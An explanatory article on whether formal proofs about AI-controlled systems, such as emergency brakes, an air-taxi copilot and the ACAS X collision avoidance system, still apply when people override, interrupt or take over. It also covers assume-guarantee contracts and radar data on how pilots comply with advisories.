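# Whether formally verified properties of an AI system survive human override and intervention

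## What a proof about an AI component covers and how people can intervene

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a system has a stated property. Engineers have applied it to railway control and aircraft collision avoidance, and more recently to machine-learning components, such as a neural network that decides when a car should brake. Every such proof rests on assumptions, and some of these are about people. For example, a proof may assume that the driver won't press the brake, or that nobody will rewrite a program after a computer has checked it. The component guarantee is the property proved of the AI component under its stated assumptions, and the human assumption is the part of those assumptions that concerns what people do. People do intervene in these ways, and designers usually want them to be able to, so it is an open question in each case whether the proof still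 covers the system in use.

### The parts of a proof

A proof starts with a model, a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. For a car, the model might consist of the controller's rule for choosing an acceleration and the equations of motion that turn acceleration into speed and distance. The engineer writes the property as a formula ("the car never touches the obstacle") and lists the assumptions, such as the states in which the car may start and its guaranteed minimum braking. The engineer then proves that every behaviour the model allows under these assumptions has the property. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, writes this as P → [α]Q, which means that if P is true at the start, Q is true after every run of the system α.

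Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, point out that testing and simulation can find bugs but cannot show that none remain, whereas a proof covers all executions of the model, even if there are infinitely many. They represented their robot's braking power and reaction delay as symbols, so one theorem holds for all values. In their models with moving obstacles, an obstacle may head in any direction at any speed up to a known bound, and the robot's control rule must handle the worst case. They add that no proof can show that the model is realistic.

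Neural networks are harder to verify because nobody writes their decision rule by hand. One approach is to prove that a whole range of actions, called a control envelope, is safe, and then to show that the network's output stays within the envelope in every state the system can reach. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) used this approach, which made possible the first sound proof of safety over unlimited time for a concrete network-controlled system. The second step applies only to the particular network examined, and nobody has proved anything similar about how a human driver uses the pedals.

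### Safety, liveness and probability

A safety property requires that something bad never happens. One example, which Mitsch and colleagues proved, is "the robot never hits a stationary obstacle." A run of the system that breaks a safety property does so at a definite moment, and nothing afterwards can undo the violation.

A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the robot reaches its destination. A robot that never moves is safe but useless, so Mitsch and colleagues also proved that their robot can reach its waypoints and pass intersections. In Platzer's logic, the basic liveness formula requires only that at least one run reaches the goal. No finite wait can refute a liveness property, because the good event may still happen. "The car stops eventually" is a liveness property, but adding a deadline, as in "the car stops within four seconds", makes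 it a safety property, because it has definitely failed if the car is still moving when the time runs out. This distinction matters for intervention because people often intervene in ways that delay the machine.

Some verified properties are probabilistic. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (2024) proves lower and upper bounds on the probability that a system controlled by a neural network never enters an unsafe state. For the lower bound, the method looks for a non-negative function of the state whose expected value never rises between steps. If the function is low at the start and high in every unsafe state, the system is unlikely to reach one. The probability comes from the randomness specified in the model, and the actions of a person who intervenes may follow a very different distribution.

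### A verified emergency brake

Take a car approaching a stationary obstacle. Let d be the distance to the obstacle in metres, v the speed and b the deceleration that the brakes can deliver. A car at speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so the distance to spare is

h = d − v²/(2b).

The verified set is the set of states from which the proof shows that the machine can keep the system safe, here those with h ≥ 0. Mitsch and colleagues base their proof for stationary obstacles on the same condition, but with a strict inequality.

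The condition works because full braking leaves h unchanged. As the car slows, the distance to the obstacle and the distance needed to stop both shrink at rate v. When the car comes to rest, the distance needed to stop is zero, so the car is h metres short of the obstacle. An invariant is a condition that the system's own steps preserve. A proof by invariant always shows that the condition holds at the start, that one round of control and motion preserves it, and that it implies the property. The proof covers a trip of any length because the second step can be repeated for each round.

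With the brakes off and the speed constant, h falls at v metres per second. A controller that acts once every ε seconds must therefore start braking as soon as h drops below vε, because its next action may come too late. Mitsch and colleagues include an upper limit on this delay in their model and write that without it the robot "would not be safe", since its control might never run.

At d = 50 m, v = 25 m/s (90 km/h) and b = 7 m/s², the car needs 44.6 m to stop. If it brakes now, it stops about 5.4 m short of the obstacle, which is the value of h. The brake can wait at most about a fifth of a second. Suppose the controller works as designed throughout, but the driver overrides the brake and holds the speed constant for half a second. The car covers another 12.5 m and h falls to about −7.1 m. Even with full braking from that moment, the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. If the driver instead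 accelerates at 3 m/s² for the same half second, h falls to about −13 m.

Real emergency braking systems let the driver override them. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's *Australian Design Rule 98/02* (2026), a consultation draft, reproduces United Nations Regulation No. 152 on emergency braking. The regulation's introduction provides that the driver can take control at any time by a conscious action, such as steering or pressing the accelerator hard down. The override is therefore part of the design, and a proof that omits it does not cover the car as designed.

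An override does not always take the car out of the verified set, though. The same regulation defines a dry road with good grip as one that permits a deceleration of at least 9 m/s², or the vehicle's design maximum if that is lower. With b = 9 m/s² in the example, h starts at 15.3 m. Half a second at constant speed reduces it to 2.8 m, so the car is still in the verified set. Whether the car stays there depends on how much margin it had and how long the driver's override reduces that margin.

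The set of states in which a learned controller is guaranteed safe rarely has a boundary that a simple formula can describe. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) computed this set for an image-based emergency braking system, separately for two network designs. Such a set applies only to the controller it was computed for, so it does not guarantee that the same car in the same state is safe when somebody else chooses the commands.

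### Kinds of intervention

Topcu, Bliss and colleagues (2020) observe in *Assured Autonomy*, a report on a series of workshops, that autonomous systems typically have to share decisions with human operators and pass control to them at certain points. They add that this coordination can itself introduce failures. Different kinds of human intervention threaten different parts of a proof.

| Intervention | What happens | What it can invalidate |
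|---|---|---|
| Override | A person's action takes effect in place of the machine's | The step that preserves the invariant, which covers only the machine's commands |
| Edit | A person changes an output before its use | The link between the output in the proof and the output in use |
| Approval | A person lets an output take effect unchanged | Assumptions about timing, if the situation has moved on in the meantime |
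| Interruption | A person stops the machine before it has finished | Liveness, and safety too where stopping halfway is dangerous |
| Handoff | Control passes from machine to person | The assumption that the machine is in control |
| Handback | Control returns from person to machine | The starting condition |

The equations of motion are the same whether a driver holds the speed for half a second or the controller fails to run for half a second. A proof that allows a delay of at most a tenth of a second covers neither case.

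Edits and approvals are easier to deal with because they come before anything physical has happened. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) distinguishes errors by whether they have had a permanent physical effect. A wrong control decision caught before it reaches the brakes or motors can be discarded and replaced with a fallback, while a deviation that already shows in the motion can at best be detected early. By the same reasoning, an edited program can be rechecked before anyone runs it.

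Approval does not change the output, so a proof about something that does not depend on the situation, such as the text of a program, still holds. A braking command does depend on the situation. If the car in the example had to wait one second for the driver to confirm the command, it would travel 25 m in that time, and the command would be correct for a situation that had passed. If approval is withheld, the proof may not cover what happens instead.

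How much harm an interruption does depends on whether it is safe for the system to do nothing. Halting a software agent midway through sorting files only leaves the job unfinished, provided that half-sorted files do no harm. Switching off the emergency brake is more dangerous. After one second of braking in the example, the car is moving at 18 m/s with 28.5 m to go, and h is still 5.4 m. If the brakes release then and the car continues at the same speed, it leaves the verified set 0.3 seconds later.

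A period of human control begins with a handoff and ends with a handback. A handoff at h = 5.4 m gives the driver a fifth of a second to start braking, and the component guarantee doesn't cover whether the driver does so. After the handback, the theorem applies only if the car's state when the machine takes over satisfies the starting condition. At h = −7.1 m that condition is false, so the theorem guarantees nothing about what follows.

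### A true theorem that no longer applies

Roughly, the theorem about the brake is that if h ≥ 0 at the start and the controller's commands reach the brakes within the permitted delay, the car does not hit the obstacle. An override makes the second condition false. The theorem remains true, since its proof does not depend on what any driver does, but it no longer applies to this car at this moment. Whether it applies depends on facts about the world, which can change when the driver presses a pedal.

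A proof can fail to apply to a real system even without human intervention. Platzer imagines taking a file containing a verified model of a bouncing ball, renaming it from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and running the proof again. The proof still succeeds, but it doesn't make any car safer. The model doesn't fit real balls either, because it assumes that a ball loses no speed when it bounces.

In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car obeying a written specification for highway driving does not collide with the car ahead or behind, however long the trip. The simulator supplied with that specification behaved differently, so the theorem did not apply to it. Its "brake" action lowered a target speed by one notch, so a car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 would "brake" to a target of 15 and speed up. Prebet and colleagues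 then trained a network whose brake action slows the car, and their verification tool found that network unsafe.

Human intervention creates the same sort of gap, but only intermittently. Careful testing beforehand has a fair chance of exposing a simulator that misinterprets "brake". But a car whose driver seldom touches the pedals may match its model for months, depart from it for half a second when the driver intervenes, and then match it again, possibly starting from a state outside the verified set.

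Engineers therefore treat checking that the model matches the system as a separate job. *Modeling and Simulation Based Engineering in the Context of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses "verification" for proving a property under specified execution conditions and "validation" for checking that those conditions hold in the experiment. In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) proved that self-driving cars following a published set of safe-distance rules do not collide. They wrote that the remaining question was how to detect, while the car is running, whether the proof applies. They do this with a monitor, derived from the model, that checks whether the changes between successive measurements of the car are ones the model permits.

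In the braking example, a monitor that ran every tenth of a second would detect the override while h was still about 2.9 m, early enough for the brake to prevent the collision if it were allowed to act. If the driver has final authority, the monitor can only detect that the theorem no longer applies.

A model of the car can include the driver. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) describes car models that switch between modes such as cruising and braking based on sensors and drivers' inputs. But if the model lets the driver do anything, the driver can hold the speed until impact, and the no-collision theorem is false. A designer who wants a true theorem about the whole car has to assume limits on what the driver does, for instance that overrides keep the speed constant and last no longer than h/v seconds. Such an assumption, together with the guarantee that holds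 under it, is called a contract.

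## Stating what the proof assumes about the person

To claim that the whole car is safe, a designer has to show both that the brake works as long as the driver stays within certain limits and that the driver stays within them. The second claim is about a person, so no theorem about the brake can prove it. Assume-guarantee reasoning is a proof method that treats the two claims separately and provides a precise rule for combining them.

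### The assume-guarantee rule

Write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨G⟩ for the claim that every system which contains the component M and satisfies the assumption A also has the property G. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, give the simplest rule for combining two such claims. With a machine and a person as the components, it reads:

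if ⟨A⟩ machine ⟨G⟩ and ⟨true⟩ person ⟨A⟩, then ⟨true⟩ machine ∥ person ⟨G⟩.

The sign ∥ means the machine and the person act together, and "true" is the assumption that excludes nothing. If the machine ensures G whenever A holds, and the person ensures A, then together they ensure G.

To prove the rule, suppose the machine and the person together had a run that violated G. The person's part in that run is something the person can do, so by the second premise it satisfies A. But then the machine has violated G while A held, which the first premise excludes. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (2022) contains this argument for communicating programs, along with the converse result that whenever the combination has the property, some assumption exists with which the rule can prove it. The assumption used in the converse is a complete description of the second component, which exists for a program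 but which nobody has for a driver.

In the braking example, G is "the car does not hit the obstacle". If the driver may do anything, one of the premises fails whatever the designer assumes. Without an assumption about the driver, the first premise is false because the driver could hold the speed until impact. Assuming that overrides are short makes the first premise true, but the second is then false because an unrestricted driver may override for longer.

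Păsăreanu and colleagues define the weakest assumption as the one that admits every environment in which the component keeps its property and excludes all others. For the brake, it is that the driver never takes the car out of the verified set by letting the margin h fall below zero. Every override uses up some of this margin, which is 5.4 m in the example. Holding the speed at 25 m/s for a tenth of a second uses 2.5 m and leaves 2.9 m. After a second of braking the car is down to 18 m/s, and the driver could hold that speed for another 0.16 seconds before using up the remaining 2.9 m. A limit of "a fifth of a second per override" would therefore be wrong, since two overrides that each respect it can together take h below zero.

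Păsăreanu and colleagues could not prove their second premise, which concerned a camera and a neural network that estimates an aircraft's position on a taxiway. They proposed using the assumption as a monitor instead, to check the network's outputs while the aircraft moves. They also proved that an assumption that uses fewer observable quantities has to be stricter, and may permit nothing. The same would apply to a monitor for drivers. It can measure pedals and speed but not whether the driver has seen the obstacle, so it must reject some overrides by drivers who have the situation under control.

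### Contracts and how they combine

In a contract, the assumption A and the guarantee G are sets of behaviours. A behaviour is one complete history of the relevant quantities (speed, distance, pedal positions). *High-Assurance Design of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Contracts* (Nuzzo, 2024) gives the standard definitions. A component M satisfies the contract (A, G) if M ∩ A ⊆ G, meaning that every behaviour of M within the assumption is also within the guarantee. An environment E satisfies the contract if E ⊆ A.

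The first definition requires nothing of behaviours outside A. Suppose drivers override the brake in 30% of emergencies and crash every time, while the brake prevents a crash in the other 70%. The contract "if nobody overrides, the car does not crash" then holds in every emergency, even though 30% of them end in a crash. The proportion of runs that satisfy a contract is therefore a poor measure of safety without a report of how often the contract's assumption holds.

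To combine two contracts, one first rewrites each guarantee G as G ∪ ¬A, "either the guarantee holds or the assumption failed". This makes no difference to which components satisfy the contract. The composition C₁ ⊗ C₂ is then

G = G₁ ∩ G₂ and A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂).

The second term in the joint assumption removes assumptions that one party's guarantee already secures for the other. Let the brake's contract be (A, G), where A is "overrides stay within the budget" and G is "no collision". Let the driver's contract assume nothing and guarantee A. The joint guarantee is (G ∪ ¬A) ∩ A, which equals G ∩ A. The joint assumption is A ∪ ¬(G ∩ A), which is the set of all behaviours, so the assumption about the human drops out, as it should under the assume-guarantee rule. If the driver instead guarantees nothing, the same formulas give back the brake's own contract, which still assumes A.

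One contract can replace another if it refines it. C₁ refines C₂, written C₁ ≼ C₂, when A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂, meaning that C₁ assumes no more than C₂ and guarantees at least as much. A software update can improve performance and still fail this test. Suppose a new brake controller stops the car in a shorter distance, but its proof assumes that the driver does not touch the accelerator. It does not refine an old controller that tolerated brief overrides, so any argument about the whole car that used the old contract needs redoing.

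### When each party relies on the other

The driver's promise may in turn depend on the machine. For example, the driver may keep overrides short only as long as the car has kept a positive margin and displayed it correctly, while the car can keep the margin only if overrides are short. Each proof then assumes the other's conclusion. Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) call such circular dependence a known source of unsound reasoning.

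For safety properties, induction over time makes the circular reasoning sound. Suppose that each party keeps its promise at step t if the other kept its promise up to step t − 1, and that both promises hold at the start. If a promise were ever broken, there would be a first step at which that happened. Both parties would have kept their promises until then, so both would keep them at that step too, which is a contradiction. Therefore neither promise is ever broken. Rules of this type are easy to get slightly wrong, and *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) uses a theorem prover to check that one of them is sound.

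The argument fails for liveness. Suppose an AI agent waits for approval before it finishes a job, and the approver waits to see the finished result before approving. The agent guarantees that it eventually finishes if approval eventually comes, and the approver guarantees eventual approval if a finished result eventually comes. Both can wait forever without violating either guarantee. There is no first failure to reason from, because "eventually" doesn't fail at any particular step. Deadlines don't help if they are conditional, because an agent that finishes within an hour of approval and an approver who answers within an hour of the result can still wait for each other forever.

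McMillan (1999), in *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness*, found a rule that does work for such properties, which requires at least one link in every circle to refer strictly to earlier times. His example was a processor in which each instruction may need the result of another. The circular reasoning is valid there because the instruction that produces a value always enters the machine at least one step before the instruction that uses it. The agent and approver can get the same structure by dividing the job into numbered parts. The agent delivers the first part without waiting for approval, and each later part after the approver has approved the one before. The approver decides on each part after seeing it. Every part then gets finished, provided that the approver eventually approves each one.

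### Ways to model a person

In *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, Wang and Pinto (2023) observe that engineers can model the machine because they are designing it, but a model of the human must account for psychological and social factors that are hard to formalise. They add that safety analysis has traditionally left out the operator, except as someone who mitigates the machine's hazards. A designer can include the operator in the analysis in several ways, each with drawbacks.

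The most cautious assumption is that the person may do anything. Mitsch and colleagues came close to this with their moving obstacles, for which they bounded only the speed. A theorem that holds under this assumption requires no evidence about people, which makes it very attractive. The theorem about the brake does not hold under it as long as the driver has final authority, so the assumption suits only properties that the person cannot violate, or machines that can refuse the person's command.

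A second option is to bound how long the person acts and how strongly. If the driver accelerates at rate a for T seconds, starting from speed v, the car covers extra ground and also needs more distance to stop afterwards. Adding the two gives the loss of margin:

(1 + a/b)(vT + aT²/2).

The brake can tolerate a single override of this size if it starts early enough to leave that much margin. The distances below are for a speed of 25 m/s, with b = 7 m/s² and a = 3 m/s².

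| Longest override the proof allows | Margin the override uses | Distance at which the brake must start |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 44.6 m |
| 0.5 s | 18.4 m | 63.0 m |
| 1 s | 37.9 m | 82.5 m |
| 2 s | 80.0 m | 124.6 m |

A driver braking gently, at 3 m/s², would need only 104 m to stop. A brake designed to tolerate two-second overrides would therefore engage before an ordinary driver had any reason to slow down, which would probably lead to more overrides. Assuming a shorter maximum override would make the brake more usable, but the assumption would be harder to believe.

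The bound on response time also has to hold in the conditions where the person will work. Wang and Pinto describe laboratory findings that cast doubt on using a single number. People take longer to decide when they have more options. They also respond poorly to a signal that comes just after another, so a response time measured for isolated alarms may not hold for two in quick succession. Low workload can degrade performance as well, so an idle operator may not respond quickly. Experiments are needed to determine whether the measured response times of pilots and drivers support a given bound.

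A designer can replace the hard limit with a probability distribution over what the person does. This is more realistic, since a few people will exceed any limit, but the theorem then gives only a probability. If a driver stays within the budget in 99.9% of alerts, and alerts are independent, the chance of at least one breach in 1,000 alerts is about 63%. The distribution may also shift over time, so data from a driver's first week with the car may be a poor guide to the second year. *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2021) points out that people grow less cautious with a machine as they get used to it, and that no model of a "typical" human exists. It mentions a probabilistic model of assisted living as one of the few attempts in this direction.

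Bolton, Bass and colleagues represent the person with a task model, which sets out a job as steps, with conditions for when each may begin and end, much like a written procedure. A model checker, a program that explores every reachable state of a model, then runs the task and the machine together. To allow for mistakes, the analyst lets the modelled person skip, repeat or insert steps, up to a chosen number of errors. In a ten-step task, allowing up to two skipped steps turns one procedure into 56 variants (1 + 10 + 45). The check covers all of them, but not a third mistake or a person who has decided to do something else entirely. Task models therefore seem better suited to pilots and nurses, who follow procedures, than to a driver who slams on the accelerator because the brake has surprised them.

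### A verified copilot and its pilot

In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) kept an assumption about the human throughout a verification project. They built a software copilot for an air taxi from rules in Soar, a framework for programming agents, and connected it to a flight simulator. The pilot has final authority.

They worked through two scenarios. In the first, tall buildings disturb the satellite positioning. The copilot compares three position sensors and counts a sensor as reliable if its reading is within a threshold of at least one other sensor's. It reports an unreliable sensor to the pilot, who agrees or disagrees. In the second, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and calls off the landing, and the copilot proposes alternative sites.

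The model includes the pilot as a component with its own guarantees. The main one is that the pilot agrees or disagrees exactly one time step after the copilot reports a sensor as unreliable, and at no other time. Bhattacharyya and colleagues concede that nobody can place requirements on a human. They treat the guarantees as expected behaviour, which simulator sessions with real pilots can test and the interface can partly enforce. For instance, a display could grey out the "abort landing" button when the aircraft isn't landing.

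They then used AGREE, a tool that proves properties of a system from a contract for each component, to prove nine properties of the pilot and copilot together. The first is that the pilot responds to alerts, which only repeats the assumption. Another is the rule about overrides, which says that the active sensor does not change if the pilot disagrees that it is unreliable.

This rule establishes that the copilot obeys the pilot, but obedience does not guarantee safety. None of the nine properties requires the aircraft to have an accurate position or stay clear of buildings. One of them allows an unreliable sensor to be active, though only if the pilot disagreed with the copilot, the sensor has only just become unreliable, or there was no reliable sensor to switch to. A pilot who wrongly trusts the satellite signal can therefore keep the aircraft flying on a false position while all nine properties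 still hold. To prove safety after the override, Bhattacharyya and colleagues would have needed a further assumption, such as that pilots disagree only when the sensor is actually working, or that the aircraft can fly on a wrong position for some time without hitting anything.

The two properties can also conflict. If the driver in the braking example holds the speed for half a second with 5.4 m of margin, obedience requires the brake to yield, but yielding would violate safety, so no brake can have both properties for every driver. Obedience is usually much easier to prove, because the proof doesn't depend on whether the person is right.

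The study leaves late and missing responses to future work, but its theorem about unreliable sensors can fail when a pilot does not respond. The copilot's contract keeps the current sensor unless the pilot agrees to a change, so silence has the same effect as disagreement. If a sensor fails, another is available, and a busy pilot says nothing, then one step later an unreliable sensor is active even though the pilot has not disagreed, the failure is no longer new, and a reliable alternative existed. The proof excludes this case only by assuming that pilots always answer within one step.

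AGREE's proof that the team has the nine properties also assumes that the copilot meets its contract, so Bhattacharyya and colleagues still had to show that the Soar program does. They wrote a translator from Soar into the language of nuXmv, a model checker, and ran 24 queries for the sensor scenario and 26 for the aborted landing. nuXmv confirmed that the copilot does not switch sensors until one is faulty and the pilot agrees. They acknowledge, however, that this is "not a perfect semantic match" for the contract. The program does not represent a recommended sensor, and it doesn't check that the sensor it proposes to switch to is reliable, although the contract requires it to.

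The work was still useful because it exposed nine errors, several of them in how the software interacted with the pilot. The copilot had no rule for the pilot's agreement or disagreement because another program was handling it. It also ignored the landing site that the pilot chose after an aborted landing. Another error was in the pilot's contract, in which the pilot chose a site one step too late. A wrongly declared variable also allowed false properties to pass the check.

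### Listing assumptions and adding up evidence

Few verification papers state anything about people. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees from 104 papers on control, verification and runtime assurance. More than half of the labels they gave the assumptions concerned the mathematical model, while human behaviour was one of several topics that each made up less than 6%. The survey excluded research on human-machine interaction, so it understates how much work on human behaviour exists overall. Still, it suggests that people who prove things about controllers seldom write down what they expect of the operator.

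Li and colleagues counted a statement as an assumption only if it could turn out either true or false, and they discarded claims such as that the environment behaves reasonably. The same test is useful for assumptions about people. It excludes "The operator supervises the system appropriately," because no observation would clearly contradict it, but allows "The operator answers every alert within five seconds," which can be disproved with a log file.

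Once the assumptions are explicit, they may need different kinds of support. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines formal proofs, simulated tests and outside assurances in a single argument. Each piece of evidence gives a lower bound p on the probability that a contract holds, and a confidence c in that bound. Composing two contracts gives the bound p₁ + p₂ − 1 with confidence c₁c₂. The bound holds even if the two contracts tend to fail together, because in the worst case their failures never overlap and the probabilities of failure add. The confidences multiply only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, which Vin and colleagues assume.

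Their case study was also an emergency brake. It takes the median of three distance readings, from a radar, a laser and a camera. The manufacturers give assurances for the radar when the car ahead is wide enough and for the laser when there is no rain or snow, but the camera has no assurance. Vin and colleagues proved that the controller commands full braking whenever the measured distance is too short. They assumed, with 99.9% confidence, that the brakes then deliver full braking at least 99% of the time. The manufacturers' assurances covered 35% of the situations, so all the testing could focus on the rest. After eight hours of simulation, the combined method guaranteed a safe distance with probability 94.59%, against 91.55% from testing the whole system at once, both at 99.8% confidence. The combined method gave a better guarantee after fifteen minutes than whole-system testing did after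 eight hours.

This system has no driver, but the formula shows how adding one would change the guarantee. Suppose trials showed, with 99% confidence, that drivers satisfy the brake's assumption at least 95% of the time. The guarantee would fall to 0.9459 + 0.95 − 1, or about 89.6%, at 98.8% confidence. The rule also requires both bounds to refer to the same distribution of situations, so evidence from uneventful commuting cannot replace evidence about what drivers do when the car brakes by itself.

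### Whether safety composes

Spera (2026) argues in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that checking components one at a time can never establish that a system is safe. The proof is a counterexample in which one agent has capability u₁, another has u₂, and reaching a forbidden outcome f takes both. Each agent passes its own safety check, but together they can reach f. Spera found this kind of dependency in 42.6% of 900 records of AI systems using several tools.

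The counterexample is correct, and Spera acknowledges that the underlying mathematics is old. It refutes a check that states no assumptions. Written as a contract, the first agent's result is "if nobody else supplies u₂, f does not happen". The second agent does supply u₂, so the second premise of the assume-guarantee rule fails and the rule cannot be used to conclude that the system is safe. Separate checks can establish safety if each one states its assumptions about the other components and somebody confirms that those assumptions hold. Spera's contrast with assume-guarantee reasoning is stronger where the set of capabilities keeps growing, because a contract written for a fixed pair of components may not cover a tool added later.

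Spera's remedy is to check the agents' capabilities jointly, using a list of the smallest combinations that lead to a forbidden outcome. A group of agents is safe exactly when its pooled capabilities contain none of these combinations. Deciding whether a combination belongs on the list is computationally hard in general, but checking a new group against a finished list is quick.

An AI system and a person can together cause harm that neither would cause alone. For example, an agent may be able to draft a bank transfer but have no access to the account, while a clerk has access but would never write that transfer. If the clerk approves the draft, the money moves. The proof that the agent cannot send money is still correct, but it assumes that nobody will send the money on the agent's behalf.

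## Checking that assumption against what people do

In aviation, a proof specifies how quickly a pilot must respond to a warning, and radar recordings show how pilots actually respond. The proof concerns ACAS X, which the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed TCAS II, the collision avoidance system that large airliners carry. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, if one may come too close, issue a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to change the rate of climb or descent, such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". The pilot has final authority over the manoeuvre, so the proof must assume something about how the pilot will respond.

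### The pilot in the proof

ACAS X looks up its advice in a table of scores. Its designers computed the table in advance, with a large penalty for near-collisions and a small one for each advisory, because needless alarms disturb pilots. The table divides encounters into about 29 million regions, too many to verify directly. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) instead works out the conditions under which each advisory is safe, proves those conditions correct, and compares the table with them.

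The proof aims to exclude a near mid-air collision, in which another aircraft comes within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of the pilot's own. It assumes that the pilot starts to comply within 5 seconds and then accelerates vertically at a quarter of g (the acceleration due to gravity, about 32 ft/s²) or more until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical rate. If the advisory strengthens an earlier one, the proof assumes that the pilot responds within 3 seconds and uses at least a third of g. It also assumes that neither aircraft turns and that the other aircraft keeps its vertical speed constant.

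Many responses comply with an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the proof has to cover all of them. Jeannin and colleagues identified the one that gains the least height, in which the pilot accelerates downwards for the full 5 seconds, as hard as the model permits, then pulls up at a quarter of g and climbs at 1,500 feet per minute. Every other compliant path lies above this one, so an intruder that stays below or to one side of the collision zone along the lowest path does so along all the others. The intruder positions for which this holds make up the advisory's safe region. Jeannin and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that no near-collision occurs if the intruder is in the safe region of every advisory that ACAS X issues, however the pilot flies within the assumed limits.

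If the model permits a downward acceleration of half of g during the 5 seconds before the response, a pilot who starts in level flight can lose about 200 feet and be descending at 80 feet per second when the response begins. Jeannin and colleagues concede that this may be unrealistic.

### Comparing the table with the proof

The table stores scores for about 648 billion combinations of positions, speeds and previous advisories. The comparison took about eight days on 480 processor cores. A combination counted as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the condition and a different advisory would have met it.

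The first check tested whether an advisory is safe if the pilot follows it forever. It covered the roughly 196 billion states with no earlier advisory in force and found about 15 billion counterexamples. In one, the intruder is 600 feet above the pilot's aircraft and descending at 1,500 feet per minute, the pilot is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and they will pass in 20 seconds. Without an advisory, the pilot would climb through the intruder's altitude while the two were still about 1,900 feet apart, and would pass 560 feet above it. But the table's advisory is "do not climb." A pilot who complies at once levels off about 70 feet higher, the intruder descends 500 feet, and they pass about 30 feet apart.

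The developers of ACAS X had already found this behaviour in simulations and were correcting it. They regarded many of the other counterexamples as false alarms, because the system often begins with mild advice and strengthens or reverses it only if the danger grows. Jeannin and colleagues therefore proved a second condition. They call an advisory "safeable" if it is safe or if later advisories can still make it safe.

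The second check covered all 648 billion states and found between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, at most 0.14% of the total. These are more worrying, because later advice may be unable to correct the first. In one, both aircraft are descending, 300 feet apart vertically and 1,500 feet apart horizontally, closing at only 90 feet per second. The table advises the pilot to keep descending. The pilot is already descending at 2,000 feet per minute, and the strongest descent advisory requires only 2,500, which is too slow to get clear of the intruder. An immediate advisory to climb would have worked.

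The wide range in the second count comes from different assumptions about the pilot. Suppose the pilot starts following the first advisory after 5 seconds and a second one after 7. The same table then has 32 million counterexamples if the pilot barely accelerates before complying and then uses exactly the required acceleration. It has 899 million if the pilot may accelerate at up to half of g before complying and then exceed the required acceleration by up to a quarter of g.

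Neither count measures danger exactly. The conditions guarantee safety but are sometimes stricter than necessary, so some counterexamples are harmless. The comparison also assumed perfect sensors and tested only the stored states, whereas ACAS X interpolates between them.

### What pilots did

The evidence about pilots comes from the collision avoidance system TCAS II. The International Civil Aviation Organization expects the same first response from pilots using it, within 5 seconds and at a quarter of g, according to *Performance Assessment of Pilot Compliance with Traffic Collision Avoidance System Advisories* (2022), by IATA (the airlines' trade association) and EUROCONTROL (the European organisation for the safety of air navigation).

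Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, analysed a year of EUROCONTROL radar data from the busiest part of European airspace. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least 8 seconds. They could not score 144 of these because the radar messages did not include the speed limit the advisory set, and they scored the rest by two methods. Method A compares the aircraft's vertical speed after 8 seconds with the required speed. Method B tests whether the vertical speed has changed as much as it should have by then, allowing for a 5-second reaction and an acceleration of a quarter of g.

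| Response after 8 seconds | Method A (1,032 advisories) | Method B (894 advisories) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 391 (38%) | 492 (55%) |
| Too weak | 247 (24%) | 281 (31%) |
| No response | Not a separate category | 77 (9%) |
| Opposite direction | 348 (34%) | 9 (1%) |
| Excessive | 46 (4%) | 35 (4%) |

The totals for Method B omit 135 advisories to level off, but a breakdown that includes them also gives 55% followed.

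Even a pilot who responds exactly as expected narrowly misses the 8-second test in Method A. Suppose a level aircraft receives an advisory to descend at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. Accelerating at a quarter of g, about 8 ft/s², the aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach that speed. Adding the 5-second reaction time gives 8.1 seconds. After 8 seconds the aircraft is descending at about 1,450 feet per minute, so Method A can score this response as too weak.

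The methods differ most on opposite responses. Under Method A, 315 of the 348 opposite responses were to advisories to level off. Many of these aircraft had been climbing or descending fast, at more than 2,100 feet per minute on average. Even if the pilot responded ideally, an aircraft at that speed would still be moving at about 650 feet per minute in its original direction after 8 seconds. Method A can count this as an opposite response, whereas Method B does so only if the vertical speed has changed in the wrong direction. Method B is therefore closer to the assumption in the proof, and under Method B pilots followed little more than half of the advisories.

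Compliance was lower when the advisory was to climb or descend. Measured by Method B, pilots followed 44 of 148 climb advisories and 41 of 122 descend advisories. Slow reactions explain only part of the low compliance. After 8 seconds, 35 pilots had not responded to a climb advisory. Four seconds later, the advisory had ended for 13 of them, 20 had still not responded, and two were manoeuvring in the wrong direction.

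The safeable condition depends on pilots also following the advisory that corrects the first one. The study recorded 29 second advisories to climb or descend, including reversals. By Method A, pilots responded too weakly or in the wrong direction to 18 of them.

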